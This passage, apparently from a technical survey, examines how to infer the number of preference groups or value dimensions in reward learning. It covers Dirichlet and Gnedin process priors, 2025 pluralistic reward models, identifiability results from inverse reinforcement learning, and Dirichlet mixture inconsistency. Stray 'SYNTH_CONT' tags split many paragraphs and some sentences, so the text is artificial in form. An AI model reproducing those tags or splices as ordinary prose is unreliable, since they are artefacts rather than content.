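| Comparisons | Dirichlet process | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| Comparisons | Elbow plot | 10 | 11 | 9 |

At α = 0.025 the prior mean is 1.1 groups, and the prior probability of three or more groups is below 1%. This prior strongly favours a single group, but the data usually outweighed it. In one of the failures, the Dirichlet process model merged two of the three groups, while the elbow plot correctly showed three.

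When the Dirichlet process model found three groups, it sorted people as well as a mixture model given that number in advance. Its average adjusted Rand index was 0.853 against the mixture's 0.850 for top items, and 0.792 against 0.791 for comparisons. But reading a bend off a plot is a weak baseline for choosing the number of groups, and a formal score for comparing models might have done better. The data were also easy in that nobody's comparisons contradicted each other. The model requires this consistency, so it cannot fit someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

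Zuccato and colleagues then took film ratings from the MovieLens website, kept 206 people and 50 films, and turned the ratings into comparisons. For each person they hid one comparison by deleting a rating. The posterior probability of two groups was about 98%, whereas the elbow plot was compatible with two, six or eight groups. The larger group had 124 people, with an average age of 32 and about 30% women. The other had 82, with an average age of 26 and about 12% women.

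This result depends partly on the choice of α and of clustering method. Zuccato and colleagues set α to 0.007, which gives one group a prior probability of 96%, and report no other value for these data. The ratings clearly support more than one group, but a larger α might have produced a third. The standard method for turning the co-grouping table into a final grouping failed to find two meaningful groups, so they switched to two other clustering methods, which disagreed about only eight people. The nonparametric approach removes only some of the subjective judgement involved in reading elbow plots. They present it as removing that judgement, but they also chose the warm-up period for each simulation by looking at plots.

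On the hidden comparisons, the model gave the correct order an average probability of 0.68, the same as an ordinary mixture with two groups. The paper gives no score for a single group, so it is unclear whether dividing people into groups improved the predictions.

### Grouping people and items together

Santi, Friel and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data*, sort items into blocks as well as people into groups. All items in a block have the same Plackett-Luce weight within a group of people, but each group weights the blocks differently. With five groups and three blocks, the model needs 15 weights however many items there are. Three blocks also limit the reward table to at most two independent directions after subtracting each group's mean reward, even if there are five groups. Unlike the features in elimination by aspects, blocks can't overlap.

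Santi and colleagues replace the Dirichlet process with the Gnedin process because they don't expect the number of groups or blocks to grow without limit. Under this prior, the whole population has a finite but unknown number of groups. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, is the prior probability that there is only one group. With γ = 0.5, the probabilities of one, two and three groups are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.063. The probabilities fall so slowly after that that the mean is infinite, so many groups remain possible if the data support them.

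If n people have formed K groups, the next person starts a new one with probability

K(K − γ) / (n(n + γ))

With three groups among 100 people and γ = 0.5, the chance that the next person starts a new group is about 1 in 1,300, compared with 1 in 101 for a Dirichlet process with α = 1. With three groups among 1,000 people, it is about 1 in 130,000, compared with 1 in 1,001 for the Dirichlet process. The real data that Santi and colleagues analyse are rankings of genes by activity in 2,617 tumour samples, so this analysis doesn't show how well the model counts groups of people with different values.

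## Setting the number of dimensions in language-model reward models

Reward models for language models also learn from pairwise choices, but the options are answers to prompts. There are too many possible answers to list each one's features in a table, so a neural network has to compute the features. Five systems from 2025 do this to model people who disagree, and in all five the modeller fixes the number of features or groups before training.

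### Several scores and a list of weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, replace the last layer of a language model with d outputs. The network reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns d scores, φ(x, y). Each person h has d weights, and the reward is the weighted sum:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Suppose an answer gets two scores, 3 for detail and 1 for humour. It is worth 2 to someone with weights (1, −1) and 0.5 to someone with weights (−0.5, 2).

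Training fits the network and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry model and a record of who made each choice. For a new person, the modeller freezes the network and fits only the d weights, which is ordinary logistic regression.

Barreto and colleagues warn that if d, the number of value dimensions, is too large, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, and its features then generalize poorly to new people.

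### What each system counts

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) computes B scores from a frozen embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model produces for each answer. Each person's weights must be non-negative and add up to one, which can increase the number of scores needed. Two people with exactly opposite tastes need only one score if their weights can be 1 and −1, but under this restriction they need two, one the negative of the other. The three people in the earlier table, whose rewards have rank two, would need three. With such weights, the number of scores needed is never more than the rank plus one.

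In *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), K is the number of prototypes, or imaginary users. One version of the model places answers and each person's ideal point in the same space, and a person likes an answer more the closer it is to that point. Each ideal point is a weighted average of the K prototypes, so someone can be 70% one prototype and 30% another rather than belonging to a single group.

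*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does count groups. Each of its K groups has its own reward function, called a head, and a small network called a router estimates from the prompt how likely each group is. The model averages the groups' choice probabilities rather than their rewards, which can make a large difference. Suppose two equally likely groups have reward gaps of 6 and −1 between two answers. Averaging the rewards gives a gap of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92 for the first answer, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.63.

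The method in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* takes 550,000 comparisons and, for each one, subtracts the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. It uses the directions in which these differences vary most as the scores, and sets a new user's weights based on how well each score alone predicts a few of that user's choices.

| Source | What the number counts | Number used | Basis for the choice |
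|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Scores with unrestricted weights | 32 in comparisons with other methods | Trials of several values |
| Bose and colleagues | Scores with weights that add up to one | B | Set before training |
| Chen and colleagues | Prototypes | 2 for text summaries, 1 for images | Expected diversity of the raters |
| Shen and colleagues | Groups | 10 and 5 on two data sets | Set before training; the data have 9 and 5 labelled attributes |
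| *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* | Directions in which answers differ | 100 of 2,048 or 4,096 | Largest eigenvalues |

### What happened when the number changed

Chen and colleagues report the largest effect, on summaries of Reddit posts with labels that depended only on length. Some users always preferred the longer summary and the others the shorter one. Going from one prototype to two raised the accuracy of their best model from 60.0% to 92.8%. Length is a single value dimension, but the model needed a second prototype because its weights can't be negative. When Bose and colleagues used the annotators' own choices between Reddit summaries, PAL scored 64.1% and a single Bradley-Terry reward scored 63.7%.

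In simulations with three true prototypes, Chen and colleagues got accuracies of 72.2%, 84.0% and 91.3% with one, two and three prototypes in the model. However, in a simplified version of the model, their bound on the error for a new user includes a term proportional to √(K/m), where K is the number of prototypes and m is the number of comparisons from that user. Ten times as many prototypes would require ten times as many comparisons from the user to keep this term the same.

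Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With 32 or more scores, accuracy on 500 new raters hardly fell as the raters' tastes became more diverse, so using many more scores than the 13 true dimensions did little harm. Thirty comparisons were enough to adapt the model to a new rater.

Bose and colleagues vary the users and the amount of data, rather than B, in their main experiments. One test mixes ten existing reward models to simulate users, so the rank is at most ten. When most users closely followed one of the ten, their method scored 93.8% and a single reward scored 86.4%. When users were most alike, the scores were 96.0% and 93.2%. On PRISM, a data set of people's real conversations with language models, the method scored 71.0% and a single reward scored 62.5%.

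With principal components, the gains levelled off beyond 100 scores. Fewer scores could work better when a user supplied only three comparisons, probably because that is too little data to determine which scores deserve weight. The figure of 100 is harder to interpret because random directions also improved accuracy in a control experiment. With five comparisons per attribute and a small base model, 100 principal components raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%, but 100 random directions reached 84.8%, so most of the gain there came from having many scores to reweight, whatever they measured. On a larger base model, the best random directions achieved only about a third of the gain.

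Shen and colleagues conclude that setting K too high does little harm, while setting it too low hurts performance. On a test with nine attributes, such as clarity and humour, one head averaged 65.9%, and the best of ten heads for each attribute averaged 92.1%. This measure favours a large K because it uses the test data to pick each attribute's best head, and those data contain only 53 to 104 comparisons per attribute. Real use depends on the router, which reached 82.2% after training on 50 labelled examples per attribute. Shen and colleagues found that the router needs more labelled examples when K is larger.

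Shen and colleagues' ten heads also seem to represent far fewer than ten groups. Six are right on at least 70% of comparisons about creativity, storytelling and humour, but on at most 38% of those about clarity and factual accuracy. Three show the reverse pattern, and only one does well on clarity, factual accuracy and humour. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. Their training also includes a term that pushes the router towards using all heads equally, whereas a prior that favours few groups would do the opposite.

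### Obstacles to sampling the number

The samplers described so far recompute the likelihood after each proposed change. If the change affects the language model's weights, the sampler has to run the model on all the answers again. For the training data that Barreto and colleagues used, that means the answers in 60,829 comparisons. Freezing the language model avoids most of this computation, because the sampler then needs each embedding computed only once. Ten scores on a 4,096-number embedding still have 40,960 weights, but one can at least try gradient-based MCMC, such as the Langevin steps in Choi and Kim's sampler, on a problem of that size.

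Adding a feature is harder than adjusting an existing one because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any particular useful direction. A sampler that draws new features at random would therefore reject nearly all of them. It could make better proposals using principal components, provided the acceptance probability corrects for how it chose them.

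Many data sets also contain very few comparisons per person. In Bose and colleagues' split of PRISM, each person supplies on average fewer than four comparisons for learning their weights. Four yes/no answers have only 16 possible patterns, so they can't place someone accurately on ten dimensions, and the estimates depend heavily on the prior. Following advice on collecting data for prediction can make this worse. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between training error and true error, and for a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each rater gives one. A single comparison can't show which preferences go together in the same person, so such data are no more informative than anonymous comparisons.

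A third difficulty arises when the modeller trains the language model and the weights together, because what each score measures then keeps changing. Sampling may have shown that a person ignores score 3, but that result is useless once score 3 measures something else. Scale is also a problem, because the network can double a score while everyone's weight on it halves, and no prediction changes. A prior that favours small weights therefore has little effect unless the modeller also fixes the scale of the scores.

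Inferring the number of dimensions on top of a frozen embedding avoids these changes, but the embedding then limits which values the model can find, much as the designer's atoms do in Choi and Kim's feature construction. Barreto and colleagues tested a related approach. They trained an ordinary reward model on pooled choices, then refitted its last layer for each new person. This did no better than using the model without adapting it. They attribute this to features learned without distinguishing raters, although ten comparisons per person are also very few for refitting about 2,000 weights.

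### Alternatives to a nonparametric prior

The most direct alternative is to fit models of several sizes and keep the one with the lowest validation error. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing K this way, and one of their training runs on the summaries took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card. The validation set should include new people as well as new comparisons, because a model can do worse on people who weren't in its training data. When Bose and colleagues ran PAL on PRISM, it scored 70.8% for people in the training data and 59.0% for new people.

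Choosing the number of dimensions by validation error also tends to leave out minority values. Suppose 2% of people care about a dimension, and adding it raises accuracy for those people from 50% to 70%. In a test of 1,000 comparisons, that is four more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Reporting accuracy separately for the people whose choices the model predicts worst would make such a dimension easier to notice.

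An eigenvalue cut-off takes even less computation, because it needs no repeated training. But a large eigenvalue only means that answers differ a lot in some direction, not that people disagree about it. Answers may vary greatly in length even if nobody cares about length, and a topic that sharply divides people may come up too rarely to produce a large eigenvalue. Measuring how much people's weights vary would capture disagreement more directly, but it requires enough comparisons from each person to estimate their weights.

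A sparsity penalty starts with more scores than the model should need and removes the ones that do little. The modeller adds this term to the training loss:

λ · Σ_k ‖w_k‖

The vector w_k holds everyone's weights on score k, and the double bars denote its length. Because the penalty applies to the length of the whole vector, it can push all the weights on a score to exactly zero at once. The penalty strength λ acts like α, except that a larger λ gives fewer dimensions. This method gives a single count of dimensions with no measure of uncertainty, and the modeller still has to choose λ, usually by validation.

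Truncated variational inference keeps the nonparametric prior but limits it to T groups. It replaces MCMC with optimisation, adjusting a simple distribution until it is as close as possible to the posterior. This suits neural networks because it can use the same gradient methods that train them. The truncation itself costs little. Under a Dirichlet process, the expected share of the population beyond the first T groups is

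(α/(1 + α))^T

Truncating a Dirichlet process with concentration α at T groups leaves out some prior weight. The expected amount is about one in a million for α = 1 and T = 20. For α = 5 and the same T, it is 2.6%, and raising T to 50 reduces it to 0.01%. Approximating the posterior is the greater risk, because the approximation often settles on one arrangement of groups and understates the uncertainty about their number.

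A model with a large fixed number of groups can behave nearly like a Dirichlet process if the prior lets most of the groups stay empty. The table compares the Dirichlet process with its finite version, in which each of K groups has parameter α/K. It gives the expected number of groups in use for 643 people, the size of the PRISM training group, with α = 1 in the first four rows.

| Prior | Expected groups in use |
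|---|---|
| 20 groups, parameter 1/20 | 6.0 |
| 50 groups, parameter 1/50 | 6.6 |
| 100 groups, parameter 1/100 | 6.8 |
| Dirichlet process | 7.0 |
| 20 groups, parameter 1 | 19.4 |

Allowing infinitely many groups instead of 20 changes the expected number of groups used by only one. The shrinkage matters much more, since without it the 20-group model would be expected to use nearly all its groups.

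Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent new users who fall outside the range of its prototypes. A Dirichlet process can, and it gives the next person a prior probability of 1 in 644 of belonging to a new group. A 20-group model with shrinkage and six groups in use gives about 0.7 in 644, so it can also accommodate new values until all 20 groups are in use. The nonparametric prior is worth the extra work mainly when the population keeps growing and nobody can set a safe upper limit on the number of groups.

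With either prior, the modeller has to compute a posterior to get a probability for each count. The five systems from 2025 return a single best fit instead, and raising K or d wouldn't show how certain the count is.

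## Checking whether the data can determine the number

A nonparametric model returns a posterior over the number of value dimensions even when the data cannot determine that number. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. If two explanations with different numbers of dimensions predict exactly the same data, more data never change the odds between them, so which one looks more probable depends only on the prior.

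### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and named degeneracy as a key issue. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and in the Boltzmann-rational model, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. So the fourth person added to the earlier table, whose rewards are (2, −2, 0, 0), could have person 1's rewards and twice the reliability. A model that fixes β at 1 counts this person's rewards as a new reward function, but a model that gives each person their own β need not.

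Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change that leaves behaviour the same. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Each state's potential appears with opposite signs on arrival and departure, and the two terms cancel after discounting. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every route from that state.

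Suppose two people can each walk to the office through a café or a park, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One gets a reward of 10 for leaving the café, and the other gets a reward of 9 for entering it. Both rewards are worth 9 at the start of the walk, and the first becomes the second if the café has a potential of 10 and every other place has a potential of 0. If both people also get a reward of 7 for entering the park, their rewards for the four steps (enter café, leave café, enter park, leave park) are (0, 10, 7, 0) and (9, 0, 7, 0). A table with these two rows has rank two, even after subtracting each row's mean, although nobody could tell the two people apart by watching them walk. Counting groups by their predicted choices is therefore safer than counting them by their fitted rewards.

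Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom remains. Their model of behaviour is close to the Boltzmann-rational one, but people also value keeping their choices varied. For any list of state values v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π:

r(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

With 64 states and four actions, the reward function has 256 unknown numbers. The policy fixes only 192 of them because the four probabilities in each state add up to one, which leaves the 64 state values free.

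Choi and Kim's models let the reward depend only on features of the current state. This removes most of the freedom to change the reward without changing behaviour, since shaping usually produces a reward that also depends on the action, but some can remain. Suppose every move on a grid leads to a neighbouring square, and the squares are coloured like a chessboard. A reward of any size for standing on black has no effect on behaviour, because every route is on black at every second step. Cao and colleagues describe the general case, in which an environment cycles through sets of states in a fixed order. If "black square" is on the designer's list of atoms, a feature-construction model can include it with any weight, and no demonstration will provide evidence against it. The problem disappears if the agent can stand still or if reaching a goal ends the task.

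*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) extends this analysis to other kinds of data. The table gives its results for the parts of the environment that the data can cover.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including shaping and scaling |
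| Boltzmann-rational behaviour, β known | Shaping, and moving reward between chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Scaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |

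Noisy comparisons determine more about the rewards than error-free ones because the error rate depends on the difference in total reward between two clips. If someone prefers one clip 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts the difference at 1, whereas error-free choices show only which clip is better. This works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. The comparisons must also include clips of different lengths, because if all clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the preference probabilities.

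Moving reward between chance outcomes matters when the learned reward is used in an environment with different probabilities. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 all average 2, so they produce the same behaviour. If X instead comes up 90% of the time, the averages are 3.6, 2 and 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new probabilities differ from the old ones. Their proof requires that rewards can depend on the next state, so a model whose reward depends only on features of the current state avoids the problem by assumption.

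### A second environment or a second expert

Observing a less patient expert with the same reward function would show whether the café's reward comes on entering or on leaving. At γ = 0.9 the café route is worth 9 and the park route 7 under both reward functions, so with β = 1 the first expert takes the café route 88% of the time either way. At γ = 0.5 the park route is still worth 7, but the café route is worth 5 if the reward comes on leaving and 9 if it comes on entering. The second expert would take the café route 12% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

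Cao and colleagues prove that two such policies determine the reward up to a constant if the two decision processes differ enough, either in their known discount factors or in their transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The reward is not identifiable if shaping it with one potential in the first environment can give the same result as shaping it with another potential in the second. With 64 states and four actions, the two policies supply 256 equations for 128 unknown state values, which is usually enough. But if the environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

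The theorem assumes that both experts share a reward function, but a grouping model is supposed to find out whether they do. It does allow for the possibility that no single reward fits both policies, in which case either the experts want different things or the model of behaviour is wrong. Observing the same expert in two environments avoids this circularity, as long as the expert's values are the same in both.

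### Three feature lists for one reward

Even if the data fix every reward exactly, they may not fix the number of features. Suppose one person's rewards for four options are 0, 1, 2 and 3. At least three lists of features reproduce them:

| Reward | One numerical feature, weight 1 | Two on/off features, weights 1 and 2 | Three on/off steps, weight 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
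| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

All three predict the same choices, so the count again depends on which kinds of feature the modeller allows. If features can take any value, one is always enough for a single person, because the reward itself can be the feature. If features must be on or off, the prior strongly influences the count. Under an Indian buffet process with the four options as rows, the prior odds of the two-feature table against the three-feature one are 4 to α, which favours two features at α = 1 and is even at α = 4. The posterior may still come to favour two features as data accumulate, because a model with fewer weights spreads its prior over fewer possibilities. That result reflects a preference for short lists, and it also depends on the weights 1 and 2 happening to add up to the last reward. If the last reward were 3.1, those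 weights would no longer fit, and this person would need three on/off features.

With several people, the rank of their reward table can be identifiable, but the axes are not. In the earlier table, persons 1 and 2 had rewards (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and person 3's rewards were the sum of the two. One description uses the first two rows as its axes, "A over B" and "C over D". Another uses (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), or "A and C over B and D" and "A and D over B and C". Person 1 is then half of each axis, person 2 is half the first minus half the second, and person 3 is the first alone. In general, if W holds people's weights and Φ now has one row per feature and one column per option, then for any invertible matrix M

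WΦ = (WM)(M⁻¹Φ)

Both versions have the same number of dimensions. To give the axes a meaning, a modeller has to either add an assumption, for example that most weights are zero, or ask people what they care about.

The comparisons must also be varied enough to reveal the rank. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) states the condition for one person whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let each row of a matrix U be the difference in features between two answers that the person compares. Unlimited judgements of these pairs determine the weights if the rank of U equals the number of features. Suppose the features are detail and humour, and the answer with more detail is always funnier by the same amount. The rows of U are then (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the judgements reveal only the sum of the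 two weights. They can't distinguish someone who cares only about detail from someone who cares only about humour. Adding a pair that differs only in detail would distinguish them. The rank a model can find across people therefore can't exceed the rank of the comparisons, however many people take part.

### Groups hidden in pooled answers

Suppose a population has two equal groups. One chooses A over B with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. If each person answers once and nobody records who answered, respondents will choose A half the time. A single group indifferent between A and B would produce the same data, so adding respondents would not distinguish the two cases.

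Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes two opposed groups from a population of indifferent people. A person in either of the opposed groups gives the same answer both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while an indifferent person does so with probability 0.5.

Two answers per person show that there is more than one group, but not that there are exactly two. The two answers would also agree 82% of the time if 32% of people always chose A, 32% never did and 36% chose at random. Four answers per person would distinguish these cases, because all four match 65.6% of the time with two groups and 68.5% with three. Four answers also rule out every other alternative to the two groups. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, the average of (p − 0.9)²(p − 0.1)² depends only on how often people give each possible number of A's in four answers. This average is zero only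 if everyone's p is 0.9 or 0.1. By the same reasoning, 2K answers per person are enough to establish that K groups differ on a question.

This requires independent answers, but people remember what they said. If 64% of an indifferent group repeat their first answer, agreement is again 82%. Asking different questions that draw on the same values reduces this problem, but the model then needs information about which questions those are.

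Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that, with at least two options and two types of people, anonymous comparisons can't determine how the options rank by average reward. For example, suppose three quarters of people choose A with probability 0.65 and the rest with probability 0.05. A again wins half the time, but in the Bradley-Terry model the average reward is higher for B by 0.27, because the minority feels more strongly. Swapping the names of the options gives a population with the same pooled result but a higher average reward for A.

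They also prove that no estimator of a very broad class, those that minimise an average loss over the data, can recover from anonymous comparisons how much reward gaps vary between people. If the data link two answers from the same person, a formula based on their agreement gives an estimate:

V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(d)²

J₁ is the probability that a person chooses A both times, J₂ is the probability of choosing A first and B second, d is the average reward gap, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. For the groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, J₁ = 0.41, J₂ = 0.09 and the slope is 0.25, so the formula gives V = 2.56. The true variance is 4.83, because the gaps are 2.2 and −2.2. The formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line, so it is good for detecting whether people differ but inaccurate about how much when they differ strongly.

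Pooled data can show that one reward function isn't enough. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and always choose accordingly. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single reward function fits this cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that richer features tend to expose more such cycles, because a model with few features treats some answers as identical and never has to rank them. On real preference data, an intermediate number of features often gave the best fit. That number depends on the data set and is not a count of people's values. A model could always ignore extra features, so if adding them worsens the fit, the cause must be the restrictions on the reward or the training.

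### Offering three options, or asking for longer rankings

Chidambaram and colleagues consider populations in which each person makes only one comparison. If half the people have weights w and the other half have −w, every pairwise comparison splits evenly, whichever two answers are compared. The data fit one indifferent group, two opposed groups or four groups in two opposed pairs. The weights may therefore span zero, one or two dimensions.

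A single choice among three options from each person is enough to distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. Suppose half the people give A a reward of 2.2, the other half give it −2.2, and everyone gives B and C a reward of zero. All three pairwise comparisons split evenly, as they would in an indifferent group. When people choose among all three options, the first half choose A 82% of the time and the second half 5%, so A gets 44% of the choices. An indifferent group would choose A only a third of the time. A's share is higher in the divided group because most people who like A choose it, while those who dislike it split their choices between B and C.

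The general theorem, which comes from econometrics, says that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights. It requires that:

- the features are known and vary freely in every direction around zero;
- people's weights are unrelated to the options they see;
- extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages to determine it.

The distribution determines the number of reward functions and the number of dimensions that the weights span, but not the number of features, which the theorem assumes is known.

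Offering three options instead of two gave a modest gain in a test with simulated people. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each chose once between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". With the third option, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third personality. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, so some of the improvement may not come from identifiability.

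The theorem and *MoPLEx* seem to conflict, but they are compatible because they make different assumptions. *MoPLEx* states that a mixture of k Plackett-Luce groups is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 items or fewer, so two groups would need rankings of at least four. For example, suppose half the people rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. Rankings of any three answers would look the same if the halves had instead ranked all four A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. This result concerns one fixed set of items and gives each item a free reward in each group. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the same few weights apply to many sets of options with known features, so choices about one set carry information about the others.

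*MoPLEx* lengthens short rankings by generating extra answers with a language model and placing them below the answers that people ranked. It proves that k groups become identifiable with at least k extra answers, if those answers all have different rewards within each group. But the annotators never saw the extra answers, so adding them provides no information about the annotators. The groups become identifiable through the assumption that the extra answers rank below the existing ones, which is only roughly true. When models trained on the data scored the generated answers, 81% came below the existing ones.

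*MoPLEx* still performed well on a data set in which the "groups" are four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness. It assigned 71% of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27% for mixtures of Bradley-Terry models and about 25% expected from guessing. Without the generated answers, its accuracy at predicting preferences fell only from 75.0% to 70.7%, although four groups and four-item rankings are well inside the range that is unidentifiable under the theorem. This is probably because the language model links the prompts, as known features do in Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem. *MoPLEx* did not infer the number of groups in any of these tests, because k is set by hand.

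### Values or mistakes

All the results so far assume a known rule that turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the rule a planner, which covers all of a person's reasoning, biases and errors. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can't tell from it alone which reward the person has. For example, someone who takes the stairs every day may value exercise and plan well, hate exercise and reliably choose what they like least, or want nothing and act from habit.

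If planners can differ between people, behaviour places no limit on the number of reward functions. A single reward function fits every population, because each person can have a planner that turns it into their own behaviour. People who behave identically could also all have different rewards. The two opposed groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 could be two sets of values, or one set of values in a population where half the people consistently choose against it. Observing people in more environments resolves the ambiguity from shaping, but not this one.

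Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy a machine follows on a person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy a loss at least half the largest possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior may not give the right one, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are about as simple as any pair can be. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. One absurd pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the observed policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that takes the best immediate reward.

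This part of the argument has a gap. The absurd pairs are built from the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the shortest program for the policy. That program might well compute the person's real reward and real planning, in which case the real pair would be about as simple as the absurd ones. An argument like the original would also show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, a conclusion few physicists would accept. But human behaviour may not come from anything that divides neatly into a reward and a planner, and then the shortest program wouldn't reveal either.

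The gap also does not affect a stronger example. Reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner minimise instead of maximise produces exactly the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. To exclude this pair, a modeller has to assume that people tend to choose what they value, as the Boltzmann-rational model does by making β positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they cannot be inferred from observed behaviour.

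Some assumptions are weaker than full rationality and still useful. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate what people want from what they wrongly believe. In their example, people compare clips of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip ends at the left edge of a grid. Someone who thinks that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left leads to the treasure on the right, will prefer this clip. A model that assumes correct beliefs would conclude that the person likes the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip as

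Σ r(s, a) + V(final state)

where V is how well the person expects things to go after the clip ends, rightly or wrongly. Two clips that end in the same state have the same V, so comparing them isolates r.

They prove that if a reward function r and expectations V together reproduce all of a person's preferences between clips, then r ranks complete futures correctly. The proof assumes that a reward function represents what the person wants, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Two people who share a goal but disagree about the grid then have the same reward function but different expectations, whereas a model without V could count two reward functions. The second assumption excludes people who choose against their own goals, so without that assumption the reversed pair remains a problem.

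### Which data settle which count

The table below assumes unlimited data and a correct choice rule with known β. Even then, none of the designs in the table identifies the number of features in one person's reward.

With finite data, a study can show that there are at least three groups but not that there are exactly three, because a fourth could always be too small, or too similar to one of the others, to detect.

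| Data | Number of reward functions | Rank across people |
|---|---|---|
| One pairwise choice from each anonymous person | Not identifiable, though a cycle rules out a single one | Not identifiable |
| One choice among three or more options from each person | Identifiable if the features are known and vary enough | Identifiable on the same conditions |
| Repeated answers to one question, linked by person | Two answers can show more than one group; 2K establish K groups that differ on that question | Not identifiable |
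| Many varied comparisons with annotator identities | Identifiable if the comparisons cover all the options or features | Identifiable up to the rank of the comparisons |
| Demonstrations by each expert in one environment | Only differences that affect behaviour there | Not identifiable where shaping is possible |
| Demonstrations by each expert in several environments | Identifiable if the environments differ enough | Identifiable on the same condition |
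| Several experts who share a reward but differ in discounting | Assumed to be one; a poor joint fit can refute this | At most one, by the same assumption |

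## Checking what a wrong prior or behaviour model does to the number

The posterior may not converge to the true number of groups even when the data could determine it. A Dirichlet process assumes that new groups never stop appearing, and most reward models assume that everyone makes mistakes in the same way. If either assumption is false, more data can move the inferred number away from the truth. This problem mostly affects value dimensions defined as groups with different reward functions, but surplus reward features can appear for similar reasons.

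### One group that turns into several

In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) considered observations from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their Dirichlet process mixture used normal components with the correct variance, so only the means had to be inferred. They proved that the posterior probability of there being exactly one group goes to zero as observations accumulate.

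To see why, we can compare a single group of n rows with an arrangement in which one row has its own group and the rest share another. For any particular row, the Chinese restaurant rule gives the second arrangement prior odds of α/(n − 1) relative to the first. Any of the n rows could be the one on its own, so the total odds are about α, however large n is.

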